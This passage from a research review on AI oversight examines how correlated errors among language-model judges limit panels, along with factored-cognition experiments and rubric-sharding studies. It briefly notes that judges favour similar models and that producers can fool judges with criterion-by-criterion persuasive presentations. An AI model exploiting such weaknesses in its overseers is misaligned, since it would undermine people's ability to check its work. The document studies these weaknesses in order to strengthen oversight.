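The average of m independent overseers has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of overseers:

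m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of ρ = 0.2, a panel of 100 overseers is equivalent to 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent ones. As the panel grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no panel with this correlation is equivalent to more than five independent overseers.

| Overseers | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
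| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

The formula describes panels in which every judge answers the same question, but correlated errors also matter when the judges answer different questions. If 116 judges each grade one criterion and their errors are independent, many of the errors cancel in the average score. But if they all misunderstand what counts as a faithful replication, they err in the same direction, and the average of all 116 verdicts is no more reliable than the average of a few.

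### How correlated models' errors are

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9% of the time. Overall, the panel got 72.0% of the items right, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

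The majority label isn't always correct on ambiguous sentences, so some of these shared errors may not be real errors. But Kohli found a higher correlation, 0.44, on a test of picking the better of two answers, where the right choices were fixed in advance. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation on the original task from 0.39 to 0.46. Smarter ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

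*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar result in a quite different task, checking labels for e-commerce. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. This panel did beat every individual judge, so a panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low.

Correlations may be even higher for probability estimates, which Bowkis and colleagues want to combine. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of this correlation probably comes from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, and the human figures come from other research, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

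The effective number can also make a panel look safer than it is, because it depends only on how pairs of overseers err. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in a pool were wrong on the same 16 of 480 questions, far more often than a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. These shared errors were few, but they matter most for oversight because no member of the panel objects.

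Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* whether the problem grows as models improve. Accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. The paper's measure of similarity, which is related to Cohen's kappa, subtracts this expected agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models and two collections of multiple-choice questions, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even in comparisons limited to models from different developers.

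Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, one Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after adjusting for accuracy. The questions had known answers, and Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores.

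### Overseers from different model families

Choosing overseers from different developers, the most obvious remedy, made little difference in Kohli's panel. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. *SynthAVE* found a larger difference, 0.53 against 0.34, but a correlation of 0.34 still limits a panel to about three effective votes.

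Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured more directly how much diversity helps. They paired 15 open-weight models from five families and had both members of each pair judge the same true and false claims from five datasets. They were interested in false agreement, which occurs when both overseers accept a false claim. If the overseers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate of false agreement is

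p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Some invented cases show how the two terms compare.

| Each overseer's error rate | Correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

In this example, halving the error rate helps much more than reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues found that reduction when they paired models from different families instead of the same family, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activations. False agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, the same change in pairing raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They also found that reading activations instead of written answers cut false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1%, but the errors were no less correlated, and almost all of the improvement came from more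 accurate verdicts.

Mixing strong and weak judges looks more promising. On a benchmark of paired answers, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, but only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one. The lower correlation seems to favour weak overseers, though part of the difference may come from their lower accuracy. If one judge errs on 5% of items and another on 30%, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.35, even if the weaker judge repeats all the stronger judge's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.07, the weaker judge would dispute more than half of the stronger judge's mistakes, but it would also wrongly dispute about 28 of every 100 verdicts, and somebody would have to resolve both kinds of dispute.

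### Mapping dependencies and condensing the evidence

Another approach is to accept that evidence is correlated and account for it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with Bayesian belief networks, which engineers use when arguing that a system is safe. Such a network represents each uncertain claim as a point, with links to the claims that depend on it. For the ten papers, the shared theory would be one point with links to all ten, and the network would give the correct factor of about 10 instead of 1,024.

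This works only if somebody notices the shared assumption and estimates how likely it is to be true. If the judge is 99% sure of the theory instead of 90%, the factor rises from 10 to about 91, so most of the assessment depends on a single judgement that splitting has not made easier. Some dependencies also involve whole groups of papers and don't appear in any pair. Prover–estimator debate lets Bob express dependence among the subclaims of one split, but its bound on Bob's computation grows eightfold with each extra subclaim, so it helps little with hundreds of papers.

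Overseers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A classifier trained to recognise false agreements from the models' activations did well on familiar datasets but much worse on new ones.

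Finally, overseers could combine fewer pieces of evidence. An agent could choose the few most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that everybody would have to trust its choice. They propose, as future research, that an agent instead write a small number of new papers that capture what the whole collection found. The new papers' score would be how well a second agent, reading only them, could predict the conclusions of the originals. The weakness of this score is that it rewards agreement with the original papers whether or not they were right. Ten papers that share a mistaken theory would condense well into one paper with the same mistake, although overseers would then count the mistake once instead of ten times.

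## Experiments with people who each see one piece

Many of the error rates and coordination costs in the last two sections are assumptions. Researchers have also observed people who had to finish a program that strangers started, or judge one step of an argument without seeing the rest.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers to explore the factored cognition hypothesis. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. One of the simpler problems is to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The organisers estimated that a player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

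The first player received only the problem, and left notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over the document and the editor. The relay ended when a player computed the correct answer, which the website checks automatically.

The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which should often have been enough for one person to solve it. Even at 90 minutes per problem, one person working alone could finish 32 in the same time.

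This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay. A small number of players did much of the work and spread it over all 40 problems, so only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. Also, nobody timed similar people each working alone on the same problems. The organisers concluded that the relay was probably less efficient than one person, at least with inexperienced players, who might have learned to divide problems better with practice.

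The players' accounts are more informative than the success rate. One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job. In one problem about prime numbers, the job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which could be done in ten minutes without understanding the full problem.

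Players adapted by making the notes easier to follow. They labelled their contributions and crossed out dead ends so later players would know what to skip. On one problem, they used several turns just to tidy the document and agree on next steps.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits. They made substantial progress but never solved it, probably because one wrong line of code recorded the first digit of each number as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding a bug like this requires understanding both the problem and the code, so it is very hard to turn into a self-contained job.

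The length of a turn can matter a lot. If each player needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for new work, and a problem that needs 45 minutes of new work takes 23 turns, or nearly four hours. A thirty-minute turn leaves 22 minutes, so the same problem takes three turns, or an hour and a half. One researcher, who had predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played it, was much more optimistic about thirty-minute turns. But the relay used only one turn length, so we can't tell from it which length is best.

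A current model can read ten pages in seconds, so it would not run out of time as these players did. It would still have to process the notes again at every handoff, which would take more compute as the notes got longer. Models should therefore also benefit when the next step is self-contained, but the size of the slowdown would probably differ.

### Judging one step of an argument

Ought later switched from having people each produce part of an answer to having them each evaluate part of an expert's work, which is much closer to oversight. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review.

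An expert read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true or, in other cases, that it was false. Either way, the expert then argued for the claim, using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step.

Each judge saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The claim passed only if every step passed.

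The analysis covers 2,722 judgements and 49 such arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The table compares the full arguments with two simpler versions, which include two extra claims.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
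| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The judges who ruled on the full arguments rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, even though nobody saw a whole argument. They also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. An overseer with this record would rarely accept a false claim, but would send more than half of the sound work back for another check.

These figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data. For each row, it picked the rule that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Under another reasonable rule, the judges of the full arguments accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones, so they were right less than 60% of the time. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read, even when it was false.

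Adding subclaims made no clear difference. The full arguments did slightly better than quotes alone, but the gap was only about one claim of each kind, and judges who saw subclaims could read up to 600 characters instead of 400. Ought hoped that deeper arguments would eventually let people judge claims about whole collections of books.

The rule that every step must pass makes this difficult. The full arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges made independent mistakes, accepting 10 of 24 true claims would mean they passed each sound step about 81% of the time, since 0.81<sup>4.2</sup> ≈ 0.42. An argument that kept branching at the same rate to a depth of five would have about 150 steps. To accept the same share of true claims, judges would have to pass each sound step about 99.4% of the time. Deeper splitting might make the steps easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier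 for judges to reach that rate.

### What the quotes left out

The mistakes show why one piece was often not enough. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described the activists as rich kids angry at their parents and as "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and other passages made this fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But those passages were scattered through the review, and the second expert could not find a short quote that countered the misleading ones.

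In the general pattern Ought describes, a quote might make a false claim seem more than 60% likely to be true, although someone who had read the whole review would put the probability below 10%. A careful judge who sees only the quote will then be wrong, and so will a panel of such judges. A stronger model would have the same problem, though it might recognise more often that the quotes are not enough to decide the question.

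Judges also failed to notice when evidence was missing. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes, and a quote can't show that something is absent. Missing evidence contributed to eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted under the looser rule, and overly complex steps also contributed to eight.

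A related problem, indirect or ambiguous evidence, contributed to six of the judges' 12 rejections of true claims. For example, a review may show that its author admires a film through two paragraphs of description without a sentence of praise. The paragraphs are convincing together, but no short quote from them is. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the rejections, so better preparation would also have helped.

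Several of these problems have fairly simple remedies. The second expert could write an explanation instead of only choosing quotes, and the judge could ask to see more of the review. Both changes would give the judge more to read, so splitting the task would save less work. It saved little in this experiment anyway, because the full arguments took about 32 judgements per claim to assess a review that one person could read in a few minutes. The method would be worth using only for material too long or too difficult for one judge, and the experiment included no such material.

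The claims were also unusually suitable for splitting. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and had instructions to choose claims they could support well with one layer of subclaims.

### Small tasks and fixed workflows in paid crowd work

Companies have long split jobs such as transcription among online workers, so crowd work offers evidence from tasks with a more obvious structure. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues gave each of 110 online workers one of three jobs. Each worker did versions of the job both whole and in pieces, in random order.

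| Job | Whole | In pieces | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up ten prices on a receipt | Add one price at a time to a running total | 42 |
| Sorting | Put seven lines in order | Compare two lines at a time | 28 |
| Transcription | Write down 30 seconds of speech | Write down five short segments | 40 |

Workers made fewer errors on all three jobs (arithmetic, sorting and transcription) when the work was split into pieces. In Cheng and colleagues' statistical model, the share of wrong receipt totals fell from about 10% to 5%. About 77% of workers found the pieces easier. But arithmetic and sorting took significantly longer in pieces. Without interruptions, totalling a receipt took about 42 seconds longer according to the paper's text, but closer to 19 seconds longer in the statistical model. Transcription took about the same time either way, probably because people already paused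 the recording to listen in parts.

This experiment avoided most of the costs in the relay because the same person did every piece. Nobody had to read a stranger's notes, and the running total contained everything needed for the next addition. The experiment therefore separates the benefit of smaller decisions from the cost of dividing work among people, and shows that the benefit can be substantial without any specialisation. This supports the idea that a lighter decision load improves accuracy, an effect that Becker and Murphy's model leaves out.

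The benefit of splitting a job also depends on how hard the whole job is for the worker. Cheng and colleagues suggest that splitting might not help people sort three lines, since they could keep all three in mind. A model has different limits on what it can keep track of, so the right piece size for a person is a poor guide to the right size for a model. Cheng and colleagues also note that many complex tasks have no obvious way to be split, whereas somebody had worked out the pieces of these three jobs in advance.

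Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, followed 22 workers in six online teams, each building a website or web application under a workflow that specified the tasks beforehand. The researchers analysed the teams' chat logs, survey answers, recorded activity and finished work. The workflows helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when the work called for it. Retelny and colleagues argue that all sufficiently complex goals require such changes, which may fundamentally limit what fixed workflows can achieve.

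Six case studies can show how a fixed plan hinders the work, but not how often it does or how much worse the results are. Still, the finding fits Dessein and Santos's model, in which a firm can divide work very finely by keeping everyone to a plan, but it then adapts less. The limit applies to fixed workflows rather than to crowds, since online experts have developed software and produced games in organisations that could change their own structure as the work went on.

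Developers have since adapted many crowd techniques to models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) analyses 107 papers and describes objectives and tactics that apply to both crowds and models. One tactic is redundancy, or giving the same piece to several workers to get a range of responses. Redundancy helps less with copies of one model, because they share more of their mistakes than different people do.

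### The argument from human organisations

Critics of factored cognition argue that these results were predictable without running a relay, because people in ordinary companies already divide hard problems badly. Most people in a large bureaucracy are decent and trying to help, yet bureaucracies often work badly and seem to get worse as they grow. Bad incentives don't fully explain this, since coordination problems also appear in startups of about 20 people who broadly share a goal.

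One of the critics' examples is a business owner who works with a lawyer on a contract. The owner understands the business and the lawyer understands the law, but an owner who was also an expert in contract law would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, and they still have no general solution. An overseer who knows what an AI system should do but cannot judge its technical work is in much the same position as the owner.

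Engineering teams face the same difficulty. The best solution to a problem with a laser may be to change the algorithm that uses it, or to notice that the customer's requirements were wrong. Ten engineers can find such solutions if they constantly explain their work to one another until their knowledge overlaps heavily. A hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each could not, because nobody would understand enough of the project.

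The critics accept that companies accomplish things no individual could, but companies use far more hours of work, and some of their employees understand large parts of the problem. Factored cognition requires that no contributor does a large part of the thinking. To handle a whole problem such as making advanced AI safe, it must also work for every essential subproblem, and a single one that people cannot divide might ruin the result.

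Defenders have a stronger reply, which assumes that copies of a model have no conflicting interests. Economic theories mostly explain inefficiency in organisations by their members wanting different things, so they imply that most of it would disappear if members wanted the same things. Copies are also cheap to run, so a developer could add as many coordinators as necessary. A good procedure designed once would work for every copy, whereas human organisations have to train each new member. The relay's players had no such procedure, and might have done much better if they had agreed on one before they started.

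People who share a goal can still find it hard to learn what the others know. During the Covid-19 pandemic, members of one shared house spent hours each week negotiating what everyone was allowed to do. They later let people do as they wished, estimate the risk of infection they had brought home, and pay the others in proportion. Members trusted each other's estimates both before and after the change, but the new system greatly reduced the negotiating. Much of the original negotiating had gone into working out how one person's plans affected the others, and copies of a model that each see different evidence would have to do this too.

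A very large tree may also have a problem that small groups mostly avoid. If someone far down the tree sends up an alarming but mistaken message, the person above may pass it on because it is persuasive. With enough people producing messages, the ones that reach the top could be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. This could happen even if everyone is honest. It remains a hypothesis, since nobody has built such a tree. Overseers would be especially exposed to the problem if the work under review contained persuasive text.

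Size is also the hardest point to settle with experiments on people. If each copy asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of amplification approximate a tree with about 2<sup>100</sup> copies at the bottom, which is more than 10<sup>30</sup>. The relay had about 290 turns. Defenders can reasonably say that its failure does not rule out success at the larger scale, where enormous effort could go into planning and checking. They have never expected a few untrained people to solve the hardest exercises in an unfamiliar textbook. Critics answer that almost any failing method could be defended by supposing that it works at some untried size, and that what we know of bureaucracies suggests greater size makes success less likely.

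The critics seem right that this reply gives no positive reason to expect success. But their argument is mostly about solving hard problems from scratch. A developer who wants to check finished work can often avoid the worst of the difficulty by splitting off the questions that have clear boundaries and leaving the rest to an overseer who sees everything. Panels of this kind would also have far fewer than 2<sup>100</sup> copies, so the small human experiments are closer in scale to these panels than to the trees that the two sides mostly argue about.

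## Experiments that split the questions but not the evidence

In Ought's experiment with film reviews, judges often made mistakes because they could not see all the evidence. A developer who uses models as judges can avoid this problem by showing every judge the whole submission and dividing only the questions. Akinwande and colleagues tested how much this helps by varying the number of verdicts per call, or decision load, while keeping the evidence the same.

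### Separating load from effort

A panel uses more computation than one judge, so if it does better, the extra computation might be the only reason. Akinwande and colleagues therefore compared four arrangements. The table shows them for 116 criteria and a panel of four, with B as the budget of one ordinary call.

| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Total budget | Budget per verdict in each call |
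|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 1 | 116 | B | B/116 |
| Single judge, full budget | 1 | 116 | 4B | B/29 |
| Pooled opinions | 4 | 116 | 4B | B/116 |
| Sharded | 4 | 29 | 4B | B/29 |

Pooling repeats every judgement without reducing the number each judge must make. The single judge with the full budget matches the sharded panel in both total budget and budget per verdict. They differ only in that the single judge must return 116 verdicts in one call instead of 29, so comparing them isolates the effect of decision load.

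The match was looser in the PaperBench runs. Each sharded call graded one criterion and could write up to 1,500 tokens, which allows 174,000 tokens for 116 criteria. The full-budget call could write at most 8,000, or about 69 per criterion, and was also instructed to work through the criteria one at a time. A yes-or-no verdict needs very few tokens, so the sharded calls probably left most of their allowance unused. Still, the token limit may explain part of the full-budget judge's disadvantage at the highest loads.

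### One submission at five loads

The main test used Stay on Topic, the PaperBench submission with 116 criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, and for the smaller loads the researchers drew six random subsets of the criteria. The scores are Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Criteria to grade | Single judge | Single judge, full budget | Sharded, one per call | Sharded lead over full budget |
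|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.631 | 0.708 | 0.748 | 0.040 |
| 16 | 0.671 | 0.691 | 0.731 | 0.040 |
| 32 | 0.569 | 0.636 | 0.757 | 0.121 |
| 64 | 0.599 | 0.632 | 0.746 | 0.114 |
| 116 | 0.604 | 0.598 | 0.789 | 0.191 |

With all 116 criteria, sharding raised kappa from 0.604 to 0.789, while a single judge with the full budget scored 0.598. In the pooled results from all five loads, the sharded panel led the full-budget judge by 0.142 (95% interval 0.107 to 0.178). The 8,000-token limit can't explain the whole gap, because at 32 criteria the full-budget judge had about 167 tokens per criterion and was already 0.12 behind.

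With eight criteria, the single judge with the ordinary budget was already 0.12 behind the panel, and it lost only 0.03 more as the number of criteria rose to 116. Most of its loss came from having to return several verdicts at all.

Sharding also helped weaker models on the same submission. It beat the full-budget single judge by 0.076 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.040 for Opus 4.6. A sharded Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.75, which beat a single Opus 4.6 at 0.68 and matched Opus 4.6 with the full budget. Dividing the questions made up for some of the missing ability, which is encouraging for weak overseers.

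A better-organised single call can achieve some of this gain. Akinwande and colleagues had one judge fill in a table with a supporting quote and a verdict for every criterion. With Opus 4.8 and 16 criteria, groups of four beat this table by only 0.019, which could easily be chance. With 116 criteria they beat it by 0.173, and the table did worse than an ordinary single call. A developer with a short rubric may therefore not need a panel.

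When Sonnet 4.6 judged all 116 criteria in one call and had to report its evidence, it accepted 3% of the criteria that the experts had marked as unmet and rejected 29% of those they had marked as met. On this submission, sharding therefore had far more room to reduce false alarms than to catch missed failures. Akinwande and colleagues also found that sharding protected somewhat against a producer choosing the most favourable presentation of the same work, but much less against a presentation that argued persuasively for each criterion separately.

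On a second submission, with 174 criteria, Sonnet 4.6 had a kappa of 0.046 as a single judge, 0.025 with the full budget and 0.165 with one criterion per call. Sharding more than tripled the single judge's kappa, but agreement was still close to chance. Giving a judge fewer criteria at a time helps little if it cannot assess the individual criteria.

### Contracts and clinical trials

The second dataset, JudgmentBench, contains legal work that lawyers graded against professional rubrics. Akinwande and colleagues gave the judge the full source contract (median length 34,000 tokens) for each of 13 tasks. A single Opus 4.8 judge scored 0.672 with four criteria per call, 0.685 with 12 and 0.538 with 20. On the full rubrics, groups of four scored 0.655, compared with 0.612 for one judge and 0.628 for one judge with the full budget. The groups beat the full-budget judge by only 0.027 (interval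 0.002 to 0.052).

The third dataset, ROBoto2, concerns the risk of bias in clinical trials. Experts answered 22 standard questions about each trial report, such as whether the trial's method of assigning patients was sound. The table shows the results for the 50 trials used to compare group sizes.

| Questions per call | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 0.340 | 0.470 |
| All 22, full budget | 0.340 | 0.456 |
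| 8 | 0.321 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.397 | 0.451 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.458 |

Haiku 4.5 improved steadily as the number of questions per call fell below eight, and asking one question per call closed more than half of its gap to a single Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet did not improve at any group size. Opus 4.8 also showed no clear benefit. In a separate comparison, Opus benefited more from the extra budget than from the smaller load, since its sharded panel scored 0.053 below the full-budget single judge, with an interval that excluded zero.

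### When one call was enough

Dividing the questions among several calls did not help when each decision needed little understanding of the rest. Akinwande and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 up to 64 code patches in one call and asked it to find the defective ones. They measured its accuracy with AUC, the chance that the judge rates a random defective patch as more suspect than a random sound one. AUC rose from 0.751 with eight patches to 0.833 with 64, and dividing the 64 among four calls lowered it to 0.757. Dividing the questions also barely improved simple checks of individual facts against an encyclopedia article at 30 facts per call.

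In a test with invented arithmetic, the single judge's accuracy fell sharply as the list grew. Giving the judge a larger budget and telling it to work step by step restored a kappa of 1.00 at every length up to 64 multiplications. A developer should therefore try a single call with the full budget before building a panel, because a low score on a long list can come from either too many decisions or too small a budget to work through them.

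### Groups of 32

None of these comparisons shows that the smallest pieces are best. With Sonnet 4.6 on Stay on Topic, groups of 32 criteria reached a kappa of 0.860, compared with 0.734 for one criterion per call and 0.697 for all 116 together. The groups of 32 also used about one twenty-third as many input tokens as one criterion per call. This is the most direct evidence so far that dividing oversight has a best size for the pieces, below which further splitting raises cost and lowers accuracy.

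However, this result comes from one judge and one submission, and Akinwande and colleagues give no interval for it. In two other comparisons on this submission, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.553 and 0.561 with all 116 criteria in one call. Scores for the same arrangement therefore varied by about 0.14 between runs, which is more than the gap between groups of 32 and single criteria. In another run, Sonnet graded random sets of 32 criteria in a single call and reached only 0.729. We can be fairly confident that groups of 32 cost far less than single criteria and did about as well, but much less confident that they are more accurate.

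There are two plausible explanations. A rubric's other criteria help show what each one means. If one criterion is whether the code contains a training loop and the next is whether it ran successfully, a judge who sees both is less likely to reject the first because of a crash. A judge with only one criterion may also look for faults more eagerly than the experts did. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

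### The cost of rereading

Every call reads all the evidence and its own share of the criteria, so

input tokens = (number of calls × length of evidence) + (number of criteria × length of each)

Suppose the evidence and instructions take 10,000 tokens and each criterion takes 100, which is close to the real figures for Stay on Topic.

| Criteria per call | Calls | Reading the evidence | Reading the criteria | Total |
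|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | 1 | 10,000 | 11,600 | 21,600 |
| 32 | 4 | 40,000 | 11,600 | 51,600 |
| 4 | 29 | 290,000 | 11,600 | 301,600 |
| 1 | 116 | 1,160,000 | 11,600 | 1,171,600 |

Four calls used 2.4 times as much input as one, while 116 calls used 54 times as much. The criteria take up the same number of tokens however the developer groups them, so with longer evidence, total input becomes closer to proportional to the number of calls. For a contract of 34,000 tokens and 20 criteria, one call uses 36,000 input tokens and five calls use 172,000 in total. Opus 4.8 gained about 0.04 in kappa from groups of four criteria on the legal tasks, so the developer would use nearly five times as much input for a small improvement.

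Caching makes division cheaper than the formula suggests, because providers charge less for text that several requests share at the start. If repeated evidence costs a tenth of the normal price, the input for 116 calls costs less than six times as much as the input for four, instead of 23 times. This works only if the evidence comes before the criterion in the prompt. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) put the criterion first in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, so the cache could reuse little more than the standard instructions.

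The other is that judges also generate text, and output tokens often cost more than input tokens. Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading one criterion per call with grading whole rubrics, using three inexpensive models. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because the judges had to write about every criterion in both setups. In a test of web pages, *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) reports estimated costs of $14.98 for separate calls and $6.38 to $7.29 for batches. The separate calls also frequently produced abstentions instead of verdicts, so the audit was incomplete despite the higher cost.

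### A model of limited capacity

Akinwande and colleagues explain their results with a simple model. A call returns n verdicts with a total budget of b, and the evidence would expose a given failure with probability ρ if the judge examined it properly. The chance that the judge flags the failure is ρ × α(n,b), where

α(n,b) = g(b/n) × h(n)

The function g rises or stays flat as the budget per verdict, b/n, increases. The function h depends only on the number of verdicts, n, and stays close to 1 up to some capacity n∗, then falls. Giving a single judge more budget raises b/n but leaves n unchanged, so it cannot restore what the judge loses through h. Sharding can, because it reduces n.

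The researchers checked this with Haiku 4.5 on lists of two-digit multiplications, half of them wrong. The table shows kappa for different loads and budgets.

| Tokens for each multiplication | 8 per call | 16 per call | 32 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.645 | 0.576 | 0.516 |
| 32 | 0.719 | 0.612 | 0.494 |
| 64 | 0.819 | 0.634 | 0.488 |
| 128 | 0.839 | 0.639 | 0.615 |

A call with eight multiplications and 16 tokens per multiplication did better than a call with 32 multiplications and 128 tokens per multiplication. Multiplying one factor for each row by one for each column reproduces 91% of the variation in the table, but this is a fairly weak test because the fit has six free numbers to match twelve results. Capacity also isn't a fixed property of a model, since the way a judge works can change how many verdicts it can handle. The step-by-step instruction that restored perfect agreement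 worked on this same kind of list.

The capacity model also cannot explain why groups of 32 might beat single criteria. With the same budget for each call, g and h are both highest when n is 1, so judging one criterion per call should always catch the most failures. But the formula covers only the failures a judge misses, not the good work it wrongly rejects. Akinwande and colleagues left lists of four multiplications out of the fit because excess budget led the judge to overthink and raise false alarms. If something similar happens with single criteria, the best group size depends on the balance between missed failures and false alarms.

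### Splitting a single criterion

Akinwande and colleagues tried dividing each criterion further, into two to four sub-checks. One call wrote the sub-checks, each was judged against the full evidence, and another call combined the answers. For Sonnet 4.6, this raised kappa from 0.738 to 0.857 on Stay on Topic but lowered it by 0.097 on the legal tasks and by 0.174 on the clinical ones. Opus 4.8's kappa did not improve on Stay on Topic and fell by 0.152 on the legal tasks. Across 11 combinations of dataset and judge, kappa rose in three, barely changed in one and fell in seven.

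The call that combined the answers did not reread the evidence, so it could not detect when the sub-checks had missed the point of the criterion. On the clinical questions, the share of "no information" answers from Sonnet's panel also fell from 19% to 14% after the questions were split, although the experts used that answer deliberately. A question about whether researchers concealed the assignment of patients may be unanswerable as a whole even if each of its parts seems to have an answer.

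*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that listing sub-criteria in the prompt had a similar but much smaller effect, slightly reducing agreement between judges on two datasets. But *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) split the question of whether a document is relevant to a search into four prompts for a small model, Llama 3 8B. In a 2024 competition, the method's ranking of search systems had the highest correlation with the human ranking on one of two measures. That task only required putting systems in the right order, which a judge can do even if it is too lenient on every document, but an overseer deciding whether to accept a piece of work needs the individual verdicts to be right.

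Adding discussion between judges also helped less than dividing the questions had. In the most useful addition, one call argued for each criterion, another argued against it, and a third settled disagreements. This added 0.040 for Sonnet 4.6 on Stay on Topic, compared with 0.177 from dividing the questions. Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge added 0.011, as expected if the judge's errors are correlated.

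### Other tests of separate and joint grading

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two ways of grading with shorter rubrics, using 5,003 judgements from nine sets of submissions with between one and ten criteria each. In 16 of 27 comparisons, separate and joint grading were within five percentage points of each other, allowing for sampling error. Only four showed a clear difference, with two favouring each method. Both gains from joint grading were about six points and came from essays by language learners. The judges were much harsher than the human raters on these essays when they graded each criterion separately, and became less harsh when they saw all the criteria together. This fits the idea that seeing the other criteria helps a judge decide how strict to be.

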